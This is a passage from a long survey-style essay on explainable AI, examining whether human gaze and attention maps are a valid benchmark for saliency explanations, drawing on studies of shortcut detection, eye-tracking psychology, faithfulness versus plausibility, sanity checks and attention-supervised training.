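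*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that sorts a model's decisions by comparing the region people marked (G) with the region the saliency map marks (S). The tool calculates three scores: the intersection over union (|G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|), the share of the human region that the map covers (|G ∩ S| / |G|), and the share of the map's region that lies inside the human region (|G ∩ S| / |S|). It combines these scores with whether the model was right to sort decisions into eight categories.

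| Category | Model's answer | Overlap with the human region | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | right | close match | trailer truck, from nearly the whole truck |
| Sufficient subset | right | map covers only part of it | tractor, from a tyre |
| Sufficient context | right | little overlap | snowmobile, from a helmet |
| Context dependent | right | map covers it and more | streetcar, from the car and the tracks |
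| Confuser | wrong | close match | moped called a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | wrong | map covers only part of it | beer review judged too negative, from "vague" and "odor" |
| Distractor | wrong | little overlap | moped called a church, from a church behind it |
| Context confusion | wrong | map covers it and more | trailer truck called a harvester, from the truck and a field |

*Source: Boggust and colleagues.*

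The human regions here are boxes, outlines and marked sentences, not gaze, but the same sorting would work with human attention maps. Boggust and colleagues tried the tool with a dermatologist, who spent half an hour using LIME explanations to examine a melanoma classifier with a balanced accuracy of 82 percent. The dermatologist was interested when the model relied on skin just outside a lesion, because cancer cells can spread past the visible edge. But the tool also brought up many pictures that the model had called benign because of artefacts found only in that dataset's benign photographs, and the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model".

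This is a single case, but it shows the advantage of sorting. Someone looking through pictures at random might have missed the artefacts, or not realised how often they mattered. A mismatch can also come from flaws in the human annotation. A machine learning researcher who used the tool on beer reviews they had already studied found that some of the human annotations were incomplete or wrong.

It is harder to tell whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building shortcuts into the training data. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to pictures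 from other classes switched the model's answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time. For a sound model, this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the saliency maps usually marked it. On the hand X-rays, the maps' visual similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from sound models, which ignored the tag, also marked it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was slightly closer to the ideal map for the sound model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). A low agreement score could therefore lead a developer to reject a good model. The blurred background was hard to detect with any method, even for someone looking for it.

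Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. To simulate this, the researchers compared the maps from a faulty and a sound model on pictures without the tag, and concluded that nothing in the maps would reliably reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were only weakly similar on the hand X-rays (0.35 to 0.39), but separately trained networks may produce different maps anyway, and a user with one model has no sound model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

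Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty models was 4. With saliency maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had told people there might be a shortcut. The maps lowered people's confidence but did not lead them to reject the models. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept chosen in advance affects the output.

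Comparing heatmaps with a human region might reveal shortcuts better than unaided inspection. A program can sort thousands of heatmaps by their overlap with that region and bring up the pictures where the model relied on something outside the object, so the user needn't know what to look for. The dermatologist found the artefacts this way. The comparison still requires that the test pictures contain the shortcut, that the shortcut lies outside the human region, and that the explanation method marks it when, and only when, the model uses it.

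Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that any fault in the explanation method also affects their tool's results. They advise against comparing scores between methods, because maps with continuous regions often score higher than sparse ones. The scores therefore can't be used to rank explanations. A more basic reason, as the husky in the snow shows, is that a correct explanation can score poorly when the model relies on the wrong features. A method that wrongly marked the lesion in the melanoma pictures would outscore one that correctly marked the artefacts, and a dermatologist who saw only the higher-scoring maps would have no reason to discard the model.

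## Does human attention mark the evidence for a decision or only what stands out?

Researchers can use a gaze map to rank explanations or expose a faulty model only if people look at what decides their answer, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Bright edges, faces and the middle of a picture attract the eye whether or not they matter to the question. People also use things they never look at directly. A gaze map is therefore an imperfect record of the viewer's own reasons, and a saliency map can score lower for leaving out a place that the viewer looked at but didn't use.

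### What draws the eye

The simplest account is that people look at whatever stands out. In 1998, Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur turned this idea into the classical model of visual salience, which compares each spot with its immediate surroundings. A later model, graph-based visual saliency (GBVS), compares each spot with the rest of the picture. Both are "bottom-up" models, meaning they use only the picture and not the viewer's aims.

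The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus found that people's eye movements over the same painting changed with what he asked them to do, such as estimate the ages of the people in it or remember their clothes. More recently, psychologists such as John Henderson have argued that where people look in a scene depends more on meaning than on contrast.

Meaning seems to guide gaze even when people have no task. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) chose 147 photographs with conspicuous regions far from the centre and from anything needed to understand the scene. Fifty viewers saw each photograph for two seconds. They looked most often at people, and they looked less at the conspicuous regions than at text or at objects whose removal greatly changed a vision-language model's description of the scene.

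The researchers then trained a program to choose where to look. It received a picture that was sharp only around the points it had already chosen, and it was rewarded when a description of this partly blurred picture came close to a description of the fully sharp one. Although trained without human gaze data, the program divided its looks among people, text and objects much as the viewers did, but looked at people less often. Programs trained to find the smallest object or to classify the type of scene matched the viewers less well.

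This is good evidence against the view that gaze mainly follows contrast. But understanding a whole scene is a different task from the one most classifiers perform. A shop sign, for example, helps a viewer understand a street photograph but is not evidence that the vehicle in front of it is a bus.

### How well simple maps match gaze

A map can match people's gaze without marking any evidence, even when those people have a task. Christian and colleagues, at Princeton University, measured the extent of this by tracking the eyes of 49 students as they looked at 200 photographs, each containing at least one person. In the social task, 27 students picked a person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to. The other 22 described the scene.

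The researchers compared the students' gaze with the attention weights of four captioning models. Each model has an encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption and assigns the patches new weights for every word. The four models combine two encoders (a convolutional network and a vision transformer) with two decoders (an LSTM and a transformer), and all were trained on the same captions. The researchers averaged the weights over the words of each caption to get one map per picture. A transformer decoder has 32 sets of attention weights, and they used the set that best matched gaze.

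| Map compared with gaze | Social | Description | Social, beyond centre | Description, beyond centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 74 | 60 | 54 | 48 |
| Transformer encoder, transformer decoder | 57 | 47 | 52 | 36 |
| Centre map | 74 | 94 | about 0 | about 0 |
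| GBVS | 76 | 92 | 20 | 21 |
| Itti and Koch's model | 37 | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| Edges | 67 | 80 | 53 | 66 |
| Outlines of all the people | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |

*Rank correlation with gaze, as a percentage of the human ceiling. Source: Christian and colleagues.*

The models with LSTM decoders reached 81 to 89 percent of the human ceiling, and those with transformer decoders reached 47 to 74 percent. On the description task, the centre map reached 94 percent, more than any of the four models, even though it is the students' average gaze on the other 199 pictures and so contains no information about the picture being scored. GBVS did nearly as well, but its maps are almost the same as the centre map (a correlation of 0.93).

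The last two columns use a partial correlation, which measures how closely a map follows gaze after the centre map's contribution is removed from both. On this measure, the four models reach 36 to 68 percent of a ceiling recalculated the same way. So they match gaze in ways specific to each picture, though less than the raw scores suggest.

A map can match human gaze beyond the centre without marking the evidence for a decision. On the description task, a map that only marks edges reached 66 percent, slightly more than the best of the four models. The comparison favours the edge map, because the researchers gave the simple maps their best amount of blur but left the models' maps unblurred. Blurring raised the models' raw scores by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. Molmo, a much larger vision-language model, beat the edge map on both tasks, with 78 and 89 percent beyond the centre, but its maps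 also followed edges more closely than those of any other model tested.

On the social task, outlining every person in the picture reached 98 percent, which is unsurprising because the students had to look at people to do the task. But the outlines are the same whichever person a student picked, and they don't include the red truck that the person was looking at.

The LSTM decoders scored high even though they spread their weights almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people concentrated their gaze on the equivalent of about 18 patches in the social task and 26 in the description task. This was possible because a rank correlation ignores how small the differences in weight are. The transformer decoders were more selective, at 91 to 148 patches, but still far less so than people.

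The LSTM decoders' maps also changed little with the task. For the same picture, their maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people's average maps and about 0.35 for the transformer decoders' maps. Choosing a model by its agreement score would therefore favor an LSTM decoder, even though its maps barely distinguish one patch from another and change less with the task than people's do.

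Christian and colleagues suggest that spread-out maps might do well because they cover some of the places people look at while exploring a picture, including places left out of their descriptions. People have to explore a new picture to find out what is worth describing, while a model receives all 196 patches at once.

The researchers also used the attention weights to predict the brain activity of eight people viewing other photographs in a scanner. They expected the best predictions in the parietal cortex, which is associated with controlling attention, but the predictions were worst there. The difference in task may explain this, because the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre and only judged whether they had seen each photograph before. The choice of encoder mattered most for brain activity, whereas the choice of decoder had mattered most for gaze.

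### Matching the task

Defenders of gaze benchmarks can reply that much of this problem comes from recording people doing the wrong task. Yang and colleagues' pilot study supports them, since people looked at fewer irrelevant things when explaining a label than when viewing freely. Some researchers still use free viewing, however. *FovEx* (2024), for example, compares explanations of image classifiers with the gaze of people freely viewing 1,003 photographs. Its own method matched their gaze best of those compared, and it takes this as a sign that the method can narrow the gap between people and machines, although the people were not classifying anything.

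*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the task can matter. For each of 4,887 scenes, ten people searched for a named object, such as a stop sign, and ten others viewed the scene freely before a memory test. Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, received similar instructions and listed the points they would examine.

When the object was present, Qwen's search map had an average correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people who were searching and 0.15 with the gaze of people viewing freely. Its free-viewing map correlated better with free-viewing gaze (0.48) than with search gaze (0.35). Gemma's results were similar. A tester who compared the search maps with free-viewing gaze would conclude that the models hardly resemble people, mainly because the human data came from the wrong task.

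A model can score high on these scenes by pointing at the stop sign. Scenes without the object are a harder test, because people then look where the object would usually be. Qwen's search map still matched searchers (0.45) better than free viewers (0.19). Maps made from the models' attention weights matched people less closely than the listed points did, but they also matched better when the model and the people had the same task.

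Zhang also subtracts each scene's free-viewing map from its search map, which cancels places that attract the eye under both instructions. The resulting maps for Qwen and for people correlated at 0.53 when the object was present and 0.31 when it was absent. Testers of explanations could use this method to grade a saliency map against the places people looked at more because of their task. They would need two sets of gaze data for every picture. The subtraction would also remove some real evidence, such as a stop sign that catches the eye under any instruction but is also the reason for answering "stop sign".

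### Looking without using

Even when people are given the right task, not every fixation marks evidence. Someone searching a kitchen for a bottle might look at the table, see no bottle there, and then find it on the windowsill. The table would show up as a bright spot in the gaze map, even though it has no place in an explanation of the answer "bottle".

People also look directly at things because they can't make them out otherwise. Reading, for example, requires the sharp central part of vision. When Murlidaran and colleagues retrained their program with much less blur away from its chosen points, it looked at text and objects less often than people do. A classifier normally receives the whole picture equally sharp, so it has no similar reason to favour small or faint details. A radiologist may recognise an obvious fracture at a glance but spend a long time on a faint shadow that turns out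 to be harmless. The gaze map would then give the shadow more weight, particularly if longer fixations count for more.

Some fixations may come after the decision. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reanalyses experiments in which hungry people chose between two snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. People tend to choose the snack they looked at last, and one popular theory is that looking at a snack makes people more likely to choose it. But two patterns predicted by this theory did not appear in the data. A model in which people first decide and then look at the chosen snack explains the last look, but it doesn't fully explain why people look longer at what they choose. The study concludes that gaze before a response probably reflects both making the decision and having made it.

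### Using without looking

Covert attention is attending to something without moving the eyes to it. A gaze map cannot show it, and researchers who study choice have usually had to infer it from gaze.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured attention more directly in *Covert attention is flexibly allocated in value-guided choice*. They had 31 people choose between two patches of coloured dots, where choosing the patch with more dots of a target colour earned a larger reward. A third, irrelevant patch had no coloured dots. While a person was looking at one patch, letters flashed at all three for 150 milliseconds, and after choosing, the person reported the letters they had noticed. Noticing a letter at a patch they weren't looking at is a sign of covert attention to that patch.

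People noticed more letters at the other relevant patch than at the irrelevant one, and more still when the other relevant patch was the more valuable. People usually favour the patch they looked at last, but this bias was weaker when they had noticed the letter at the other patch. *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making* (Li, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account from the same Oxford group published as a preprint by *eLife*, adds that attention to a valuable patch at the side reduces attention to the patch being looked at. So while people look at one option, their attention may be moving to another, and this shift partly guides their choice.

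The link with choice is a correlation, and choosing between separate patches for money is not much like naming an object. Face recognition is closer to what classifiers do, and it shows the gap between gaze and evidence more clearly. Western viewers tend to look at the eyes of a face, while East Asian viewers look more at the nose, and both groups recognise faces equally well. Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010), in *Putting Culture Under the 'Spotlight' Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, tested whether the two groups use different features. Thirty Western and 30 Chinese participants viewed faces through a window that followed their gaze, with everything outside it hidden.

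With a window two or five degrees wide, someone looking at the nose couldn't see the eyes or mouth. The Chinese participants then looked mainly at the eyes, as the Western participants did, and with the five-degree window both groups also looked at the mouth. With an eight-degree window, which showed the eyes and mouth from the nose, the Chinese participants went back to looking at the nose. Apparently they looked there because it was a good place to see the other features from. A gaze map would mark the nose as the evidence and give little weight to the features they needed.

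A person looking at the nose can also see the mouth, so the network that emphasised the mouth in Stefani and colleagues' study may have differed less from people than it appears.

### Hiding what people look at

A more direct test is to hide whatever a person is looking at and check whether their answers change. In *Distinct contributions of foveal and extrafoveal visual information to emotion judgments*, Atkinson, Duran and colleagues (2025) asked 35 people to judge whether faces showed anger, disgust, fear, surprise or sadness. A grey disc two degrees wide, roughly the size of the fovea, followed each person's gaze and covered the spot they were looking at. Their accuracy did not reliably change. It also held up when the disc showed misleading information, the matching part of the same person's neutral face. Showing only the two-degree spot reduced accuracy for all five emotions, but this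 hides far more of the face than the disc does, so comparing the two results isn't fair.

The features people looked at could still have been useful, because the disc moves with the eyes and covers the mouth only while the person is looking at it. When they look at the eyes, they can see the mouth again at the edge of their view. The experiment shows that people can do this task without sharp central vision, which is the part of vision a gaze map records. Their gaze was still related to their decisions. They looked more at features that earlier research had found informative for each emotion, and when they answered wrongly, they had tended to look at features typical of the emotion they mistakenly chose.

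A larger mask can lower performance. Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, asked 15 bird experts and 15 novices whether two photographs showed the same species. The birds were about 14 degrees long. Masking a little over five degrees under the gaze lowered participants' sensitivity (d′, where 0 is chance) from 2.57 with the full view to 2.07. Showing only the region under the gaze left it at 2.46, not reliably different from the full view. In this task, the region people looked at contained much of what they needed. However, the researchers had used a pilot study to choose a mask size that would impair novices, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about birds in general.

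Experts and novices looked at the same parts of the birds, with about 44 percent of their viewing time on the head and 23 percent on the wings, but the experts were far more accurate (3.03 against 1.70). Among the fastest responses, the mask impaired the novices and had no reliable effect on the experts, who seem to have used more of what lay outside the mask. This result is tentative, because the groups were small and the difference was borderline for the very fastest responses. If it holds, two people can produce nearly the same gaze map while using different evidence, and a benchmark based on those maps can't capture the difference.

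Hagen and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier face experiment by Van Belle and colleagues. Hiding the feature people were looking at barely affected their recognition of upright faces but greatly reduced their recognition of upside-down ones, although people move their eyes similarly over both.

None of these masks stays in one place, so none measures how much a particular feature contributes to the answer. Kollmorgen, Nortmann and colleagues (2010), in *Influence of Low-Level Stimulus Features, Task Dependent Factors, and Spatial Biases*, came closer. They showed 75 people pictures mostly reduced to between one and five soft-edged patches on a grey background. The participants classified faces by expression or gender, and forest scenes by whether they were open or showed signs of human activity.

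The researchers measured each patch's information by how strongly it led people to the same answer. They subtracted the entropy of the answers people gave from the entropy expected if people chose at random. With four possible expressions, a patch carries 2 bits if everyone gives the same answer and none if the answers are evenly divided. The researchers then compared each patch's information, contrast, and position with how often people looked at it. They scored position using centre bias and the usual length and direction of eye movements.

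| Task | Contrast | Information | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Human activity in a forest | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Open or closed forest | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

*Correlation with how often people looked at a patch. Source: Kollmorgen and colleagues.*

Information predicted gaze better than contrast did in all four tasks, so people don't look only at what stands out. But position was the best predictor in every task except facial expression, and information, contrast and position together explained only 25 to 48 percent of the variation in gaze. Even for expressions, gaze followed information only loosely. On one smiling face, the patch on the mouth carried 1.84 bits of information and the patch on an eye carried 0.40, but people looked at the mouth only slightly more often.

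Pictures cut into patches are unusual, and people may move their eyes differently over whole photographs. Benchmark builders could still use a similar test to find out whether gaze is a reasonable standard for their task. By these figures, gaze is a much better standard for judging expressions than for judging whether a forest is open. Builders could also skip gaze and grade saliency maps against the information in each patch, which is a measure of what changed people's answers. That would take many more trials, since Kollmorgen and colleagues needed 21,000 for four simple tasks.

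## Can an explanation match human attention and still be wrong about the model?

Even a perfect record of the evidence a person used would describe only that person. A saliency map is supposed to describe a model, which may have reached the same answer from different evidence.

### A duck on the water

Suppose a bird classifier gives a photograph a score of 1.0 for "duck", with 0.9 coming from the water and 0.1 from the duck. If we divide the photograph into 100 equal squares, the duck fills 20, the water fills 20, and sky and grass fill the other 60. The squares within each region contribute equally, and the sky and grass add nothing to the score. When people mark the evidence for "duck", they mark the duck.

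One explanation method marks the duck and another marks the water. The duck map matches the human attention map perfectly, while the water map has a Pearson correlation of −0.25 with it. The deletion test reverses this ranking. Painting over the 20 squares in the duck map lowers the score only to 0.9, but painting over the 20 in the water map lowers it to 0.1.

| Map | Correlation with the human map | Score after 20 deletions | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
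|---|---|---|---|
| Duck only | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Random order | about 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Water only | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Water and duck, weighted 9 to 1 | −0.14 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

*The tester deletes unmarked squares in random order.*

The duck map does slightly worse than a random map on the deletion test, because the squares it ranks highest hardly affect the classifier's score. The most accurate map, in the last row, correlates negatively with human attention. A developer who trusts the duck map will expect the classifier to recognise ducks on land, where its score would fall to 0.1. The water map would give the developer a reason to test the classifier on those images.

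If 0.9 of the score came from the duck and 0.1 from the water, the duck map would beat the water map on both tests. Agreement with people therefore ranks these maps correctly only when the classifier uses the evidence people use, and the developer wanted the map to show whether it does.

### Why human judgement can't show that a map is faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's judgements of an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparisons with human-provided answers, because an explanation method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, and a human answer shows what the model should have done.

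In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may base a legal decision on reasons the model never used.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could take highlighted content words as a sign that the answer was correct. But the highlights wouldn't show what the model used, because they were chosen at random.

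Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that even a guarantee about which words a model used may not be enough to explain its decision. They examine text classifiers with two parts, a selector that highlights some words and a predictor that receives only those words. The selector processes the whole text and may already have determined the answer, even though researchers usually call these highlights faithful because they are provably the predictor's only input.

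One of their examples is a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but regrets that it is so short. A selector trained to imitate human highlights could decide on "negative" because of the word "Iran" and then highlight "disappointed". The highlight would look sensible but hide the influence of "Iran". They also trained a separate program to guess such a model's decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On one set of film reviews, it was right 69 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. This doesn't prove that the model's own predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it.

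Wang and Wang (2022) call the general problem "the pitfall of plausibility" in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. When a model uses sensible evidence, faithful maps score high against human attention and unfaithful ones score low. When it doesn't, faithful maps score low and unfaithful ones may score high or low.

To demonstrate this, they used a model whose workings they knew exactly, a linear classifier of handwritten digits. In this classifier, a pixel's contribution to a digit's score is its brightness multiplied by a weight. The pixel with the largest contribution was always inside the box around the digit, so the exact explanation scored 100 percent in the pointing game. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most, and by the same amount for all ten digits. The classifier therefore gave the same answers, with 79.5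 percent accuracy, but the exact explanation now scored zero in the pointing game.

The demonstration is somewhat artificial because the corner pixel adds the same amount to every digit's score, which can't change which score is highest. The pixel therefore helps explain the score for "7" but not why the classifier ranked "7" above "1". A map of the difference between those two scores would leave the corner out. Still, an explanation that was exactly right about the score it explained got the lowest possible result in the pointing game.

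Wang and Wang also used an untrained VGG-16 network, which classifies about 0.1 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. They raised this to 99.96 percent by changing the photographs in ways too small for people to notice. Grad-CAM's maps for the untrained network on these altered photographs look much less sensible than its maps for the trained version on ordinary photographs, which mark the objects neatly. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights that responds to invisible changes to rely on the visible objects, yet someone judging by plausibility would blame Grad-CAM for the odd maps. It is unknown whether Grad-CAM describes the untrained network correctly.

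*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* traces the mistake to the way researchers evaluate classifiers. A classifier is supposed to reproduce human labels, so they are a suitable standard for it. An explanation method is more like a microscope or an MRI scanner, and should be judged by how accurately it shows the model's decision process. Researchers can't easily observe that process in any other way, so they use a person's explanation as the standard instead.

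The comparison with a scanner also suggests a limited use for human attention. If a scan shows no recognisable organs, a radiologist suspects the scanner before the patient, because radiologists know roughly what is inside a patient. Similarly, if models usually relied on what people rely on, an explanation that looked nothing like human attention could be a reason to suspect the explanation method before the model.

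### What the causal diagram leaves open

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also argues more formally, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The model and the explanation method together produce the explanation. The faithfulness score depends on the explanation and the model, and the agreement score depends on the explanation and the human explanation. The two scores are therefore connected only through the explanation. Once the explanation is fixed, the scores are independent, and the paper concludes that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness.

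This conclusion is too strong. Fixing the explanation means considering a single map, but a benchmark compares many maps, and both scores depend on the map. Suppose ten methods explain a classifier that relies on the duck, and some of them are noisier than others. The noisier maps miss more of the duck, so they match human attention less closely and do worse on the deletion test. The two scores would then be strongly correlated even if the diagram were correct. For a classifier that relies on the water, the correlation could be negative.

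The argument also holds only if nothing else connects people's explanations with the model. But developers train classifiers on labels that people chose, so models may learn to use the same evidence people use. Agreement would then be some evidence of faithfulness even for a single map, though how strong is an empirical question.

The evidence so far is mixed. Liu and colleagues found correlations of only −0.04 to 0.18, image by image, between agreement with human attention and faithfulness for object detectors. Shen's (2025) comparison of whole methods in *GLIMPSE* is more favourable. It uses the human maps that Das and colleagues collected for visual question answering, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Shen's own method, also called GLIMPSE, combines attention weights with gradients, as does an older method called TMME.

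| Map | Rank correlation with people | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.321 | 0.719 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.251 | 0.782 |
| Raw attention weights | 0.015 | 0.249 | 0.723 |
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.133 | 0.901 |
| TMME, all layers | −0.153 | 0.194 | 0.896 |
| Human attention map | – | 0.502 | 0.589 |

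*Insertion and deletion cover the top 30 percent of image patches. Source: Shen.*

The methods that match people better are mostly also more faithful. Ranking them by agreement and by insertion gives the same order, except that the last two are swapped. The human maps beat every method on both tests, so this model apparently relies on much the same regions as people. Based on the duck example, agreement should work under that condition. But there are only six methods and one model, and four of the methods hardly match people at all. The result mainly suggests that agreement can identify methods that fail on a large transformer, and is weaker evidence that it can choose between two good ones.

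### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can match human attention and still contain little information about the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and making new maps at each stage. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change.

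Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. These unchanged maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. With Integrated Gradients, the map's pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, so someone looking only at the outline would not have noticed the change.

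In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in a picture of a handwritten zero. A person would mark it too, so its map could get a high agreement score even though the network had learned nothing useful about digits. This is a concern for benchmarks because guided backpropagation belongs to the family of methods that matched human attention most closely in Langlois and colleagues' comparison.

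Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the test pictures were too simple. If a picture contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond most strongly to that object. The maps for the random and trained networks will then look alike even though the method has described both networks correctly. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for this network and both objects for an untrained one. They also used pictures of a digit with a shape added, training one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. For each network, the method marked the item it had been trained to identify.

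Guided backpropagation therefore depends on what a network has learned to use, even if it can't separate the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog" within one network. The results are mostly example pictures, and Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map unrelated to the model explains nothing. Their criticism of the test pictures also applies to human attention benchmarks. A person, a trained network, a random network and an edge detector may all mark the same place on a photograph of one centred object. Pictures in which only one of several objects determines the label are a better test.

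### Training models to match people

Like Fel and colleagues, other researchers have trained models to match human attention. If this helps a model answer more questions correctly, the model may appear to have learned to use the right regions.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained visual question answering networks to match human attention, using Das and colleagues' human maps for about 6 percent of the training data. HINT ranks the regions of a picture by human attention and by the gradient of the correct answer's score, then penalises the network for every pair of regions that the two rankings put in opposite order. The total penalty is Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λL, where α(r) is the gradient score of region r, the sum covers the misordered pairs, L is the ordinary error on the questions, and λ sets the weight of L.

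They tested the network on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers change between training and testing. The usual answer to "What sport…?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that answers without using the picture does badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5 to 46.7 percent. It also raised the rank correlation between the network's gradient-based importance scores and the human maps, though only from −0.09 to 0.18.

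Training the network's attention weights to match human attention had no such effect, leaving accuracy at 39.4 percent. To find out why, Selvaraju and colleagues masked regions one at a time and recorded how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights. Later layers can make little use of a region even if it receives a large attention weight. A heatmap of the weights can therefore be trained to match human attention and still be a poor guide to which regions affected the answer.

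The gain from HINT may not show that the network used the right regions either. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the experiment with deliberately wrong regions, and did the same with SCR, a similar method that takes its regions from people's written explanations.

| Regions the network learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
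| None (original network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions relevant to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Regions irrelevant to people | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

*Percentage of VQA-CP test questions answered correctly. Source: Shrestha and colleagues.*

Shrestha and colleagues explain that any of these penalties interferes with training enough to make the network forget which answers were common. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84 percent to between 70 and 76 percent. To check the explanation, they dropped the regions and used a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer towards zero. Applying this penalty to just 1 percent of the data gave 48.9 percent accuracy on the test.

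Human regions somewhat changed what the networks relied on. The region that most influenced a correct answer was more often among the three most relevant ones, but this was still true of only 30 percent of HINT's correct answers and 20 percent of SCR's.

Later work is more favourable to training on human data. Reich and Schultz (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the picture data given to these networks often lacks the relevant information, and report that the methods can work much better when it is present. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) rewarded the network for matching people, and also trained it to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, and to ignore changes in unimportant ones. This improved accuracy, and random regions did not produce the same improvement.

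Ying and colleagues then examined individual questions and found that plausible explanations, meaning those that matched human attention, went with more accurate predictions only when a separate test had found them faithful. They conclude that plausibility alone should not count as evidence that a model is right for the right reasons.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, includes a control like Shrestha and colleagues', but not for its best method. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects or searched pictures. They used a large model to turn the fixations into written reasoning that linked each step to a location, then trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on this reasoning. They measured, in bits per fixation, how well the locations the smaller model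 named predicted human fixations on new pictures. A map with no spatial information scores 0, and half of the human data scores 1.97 when used to predict the other half.

When the written reasoning had to cover every fixation, the trained model answered 55.9 percent of questions correctly and scored 1.04 bits. Shuffling the fixations among the pictures cut the score to 0.01 bits but left accuracy at 55.8 percent. With the correct gaze data, the model learned to name the places people look at but didn't get better at answering questions.

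The best method let the large model ignore fixations and add locations of its own. It reached 65.3 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for the same procedure without gaze. After further training that rewarded correct answers and used no gaze, both versions reached 68.8 percent. The version that had started with gaze still matched people better (1.15 against 0.99 bits), and its locations were more often on or near the thing it was describing (84.1 against 79.8 percent). Sarch and colleagues did not test this method with shuffled fixations, so some of the benefit could come from giving the large model any list of locations to start from. The named locations are also outputs, like the maps in Wang and Vallejo's study, so they don't show what the model relied on.

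### Faulty tests, several faithful maps and other valid evidence

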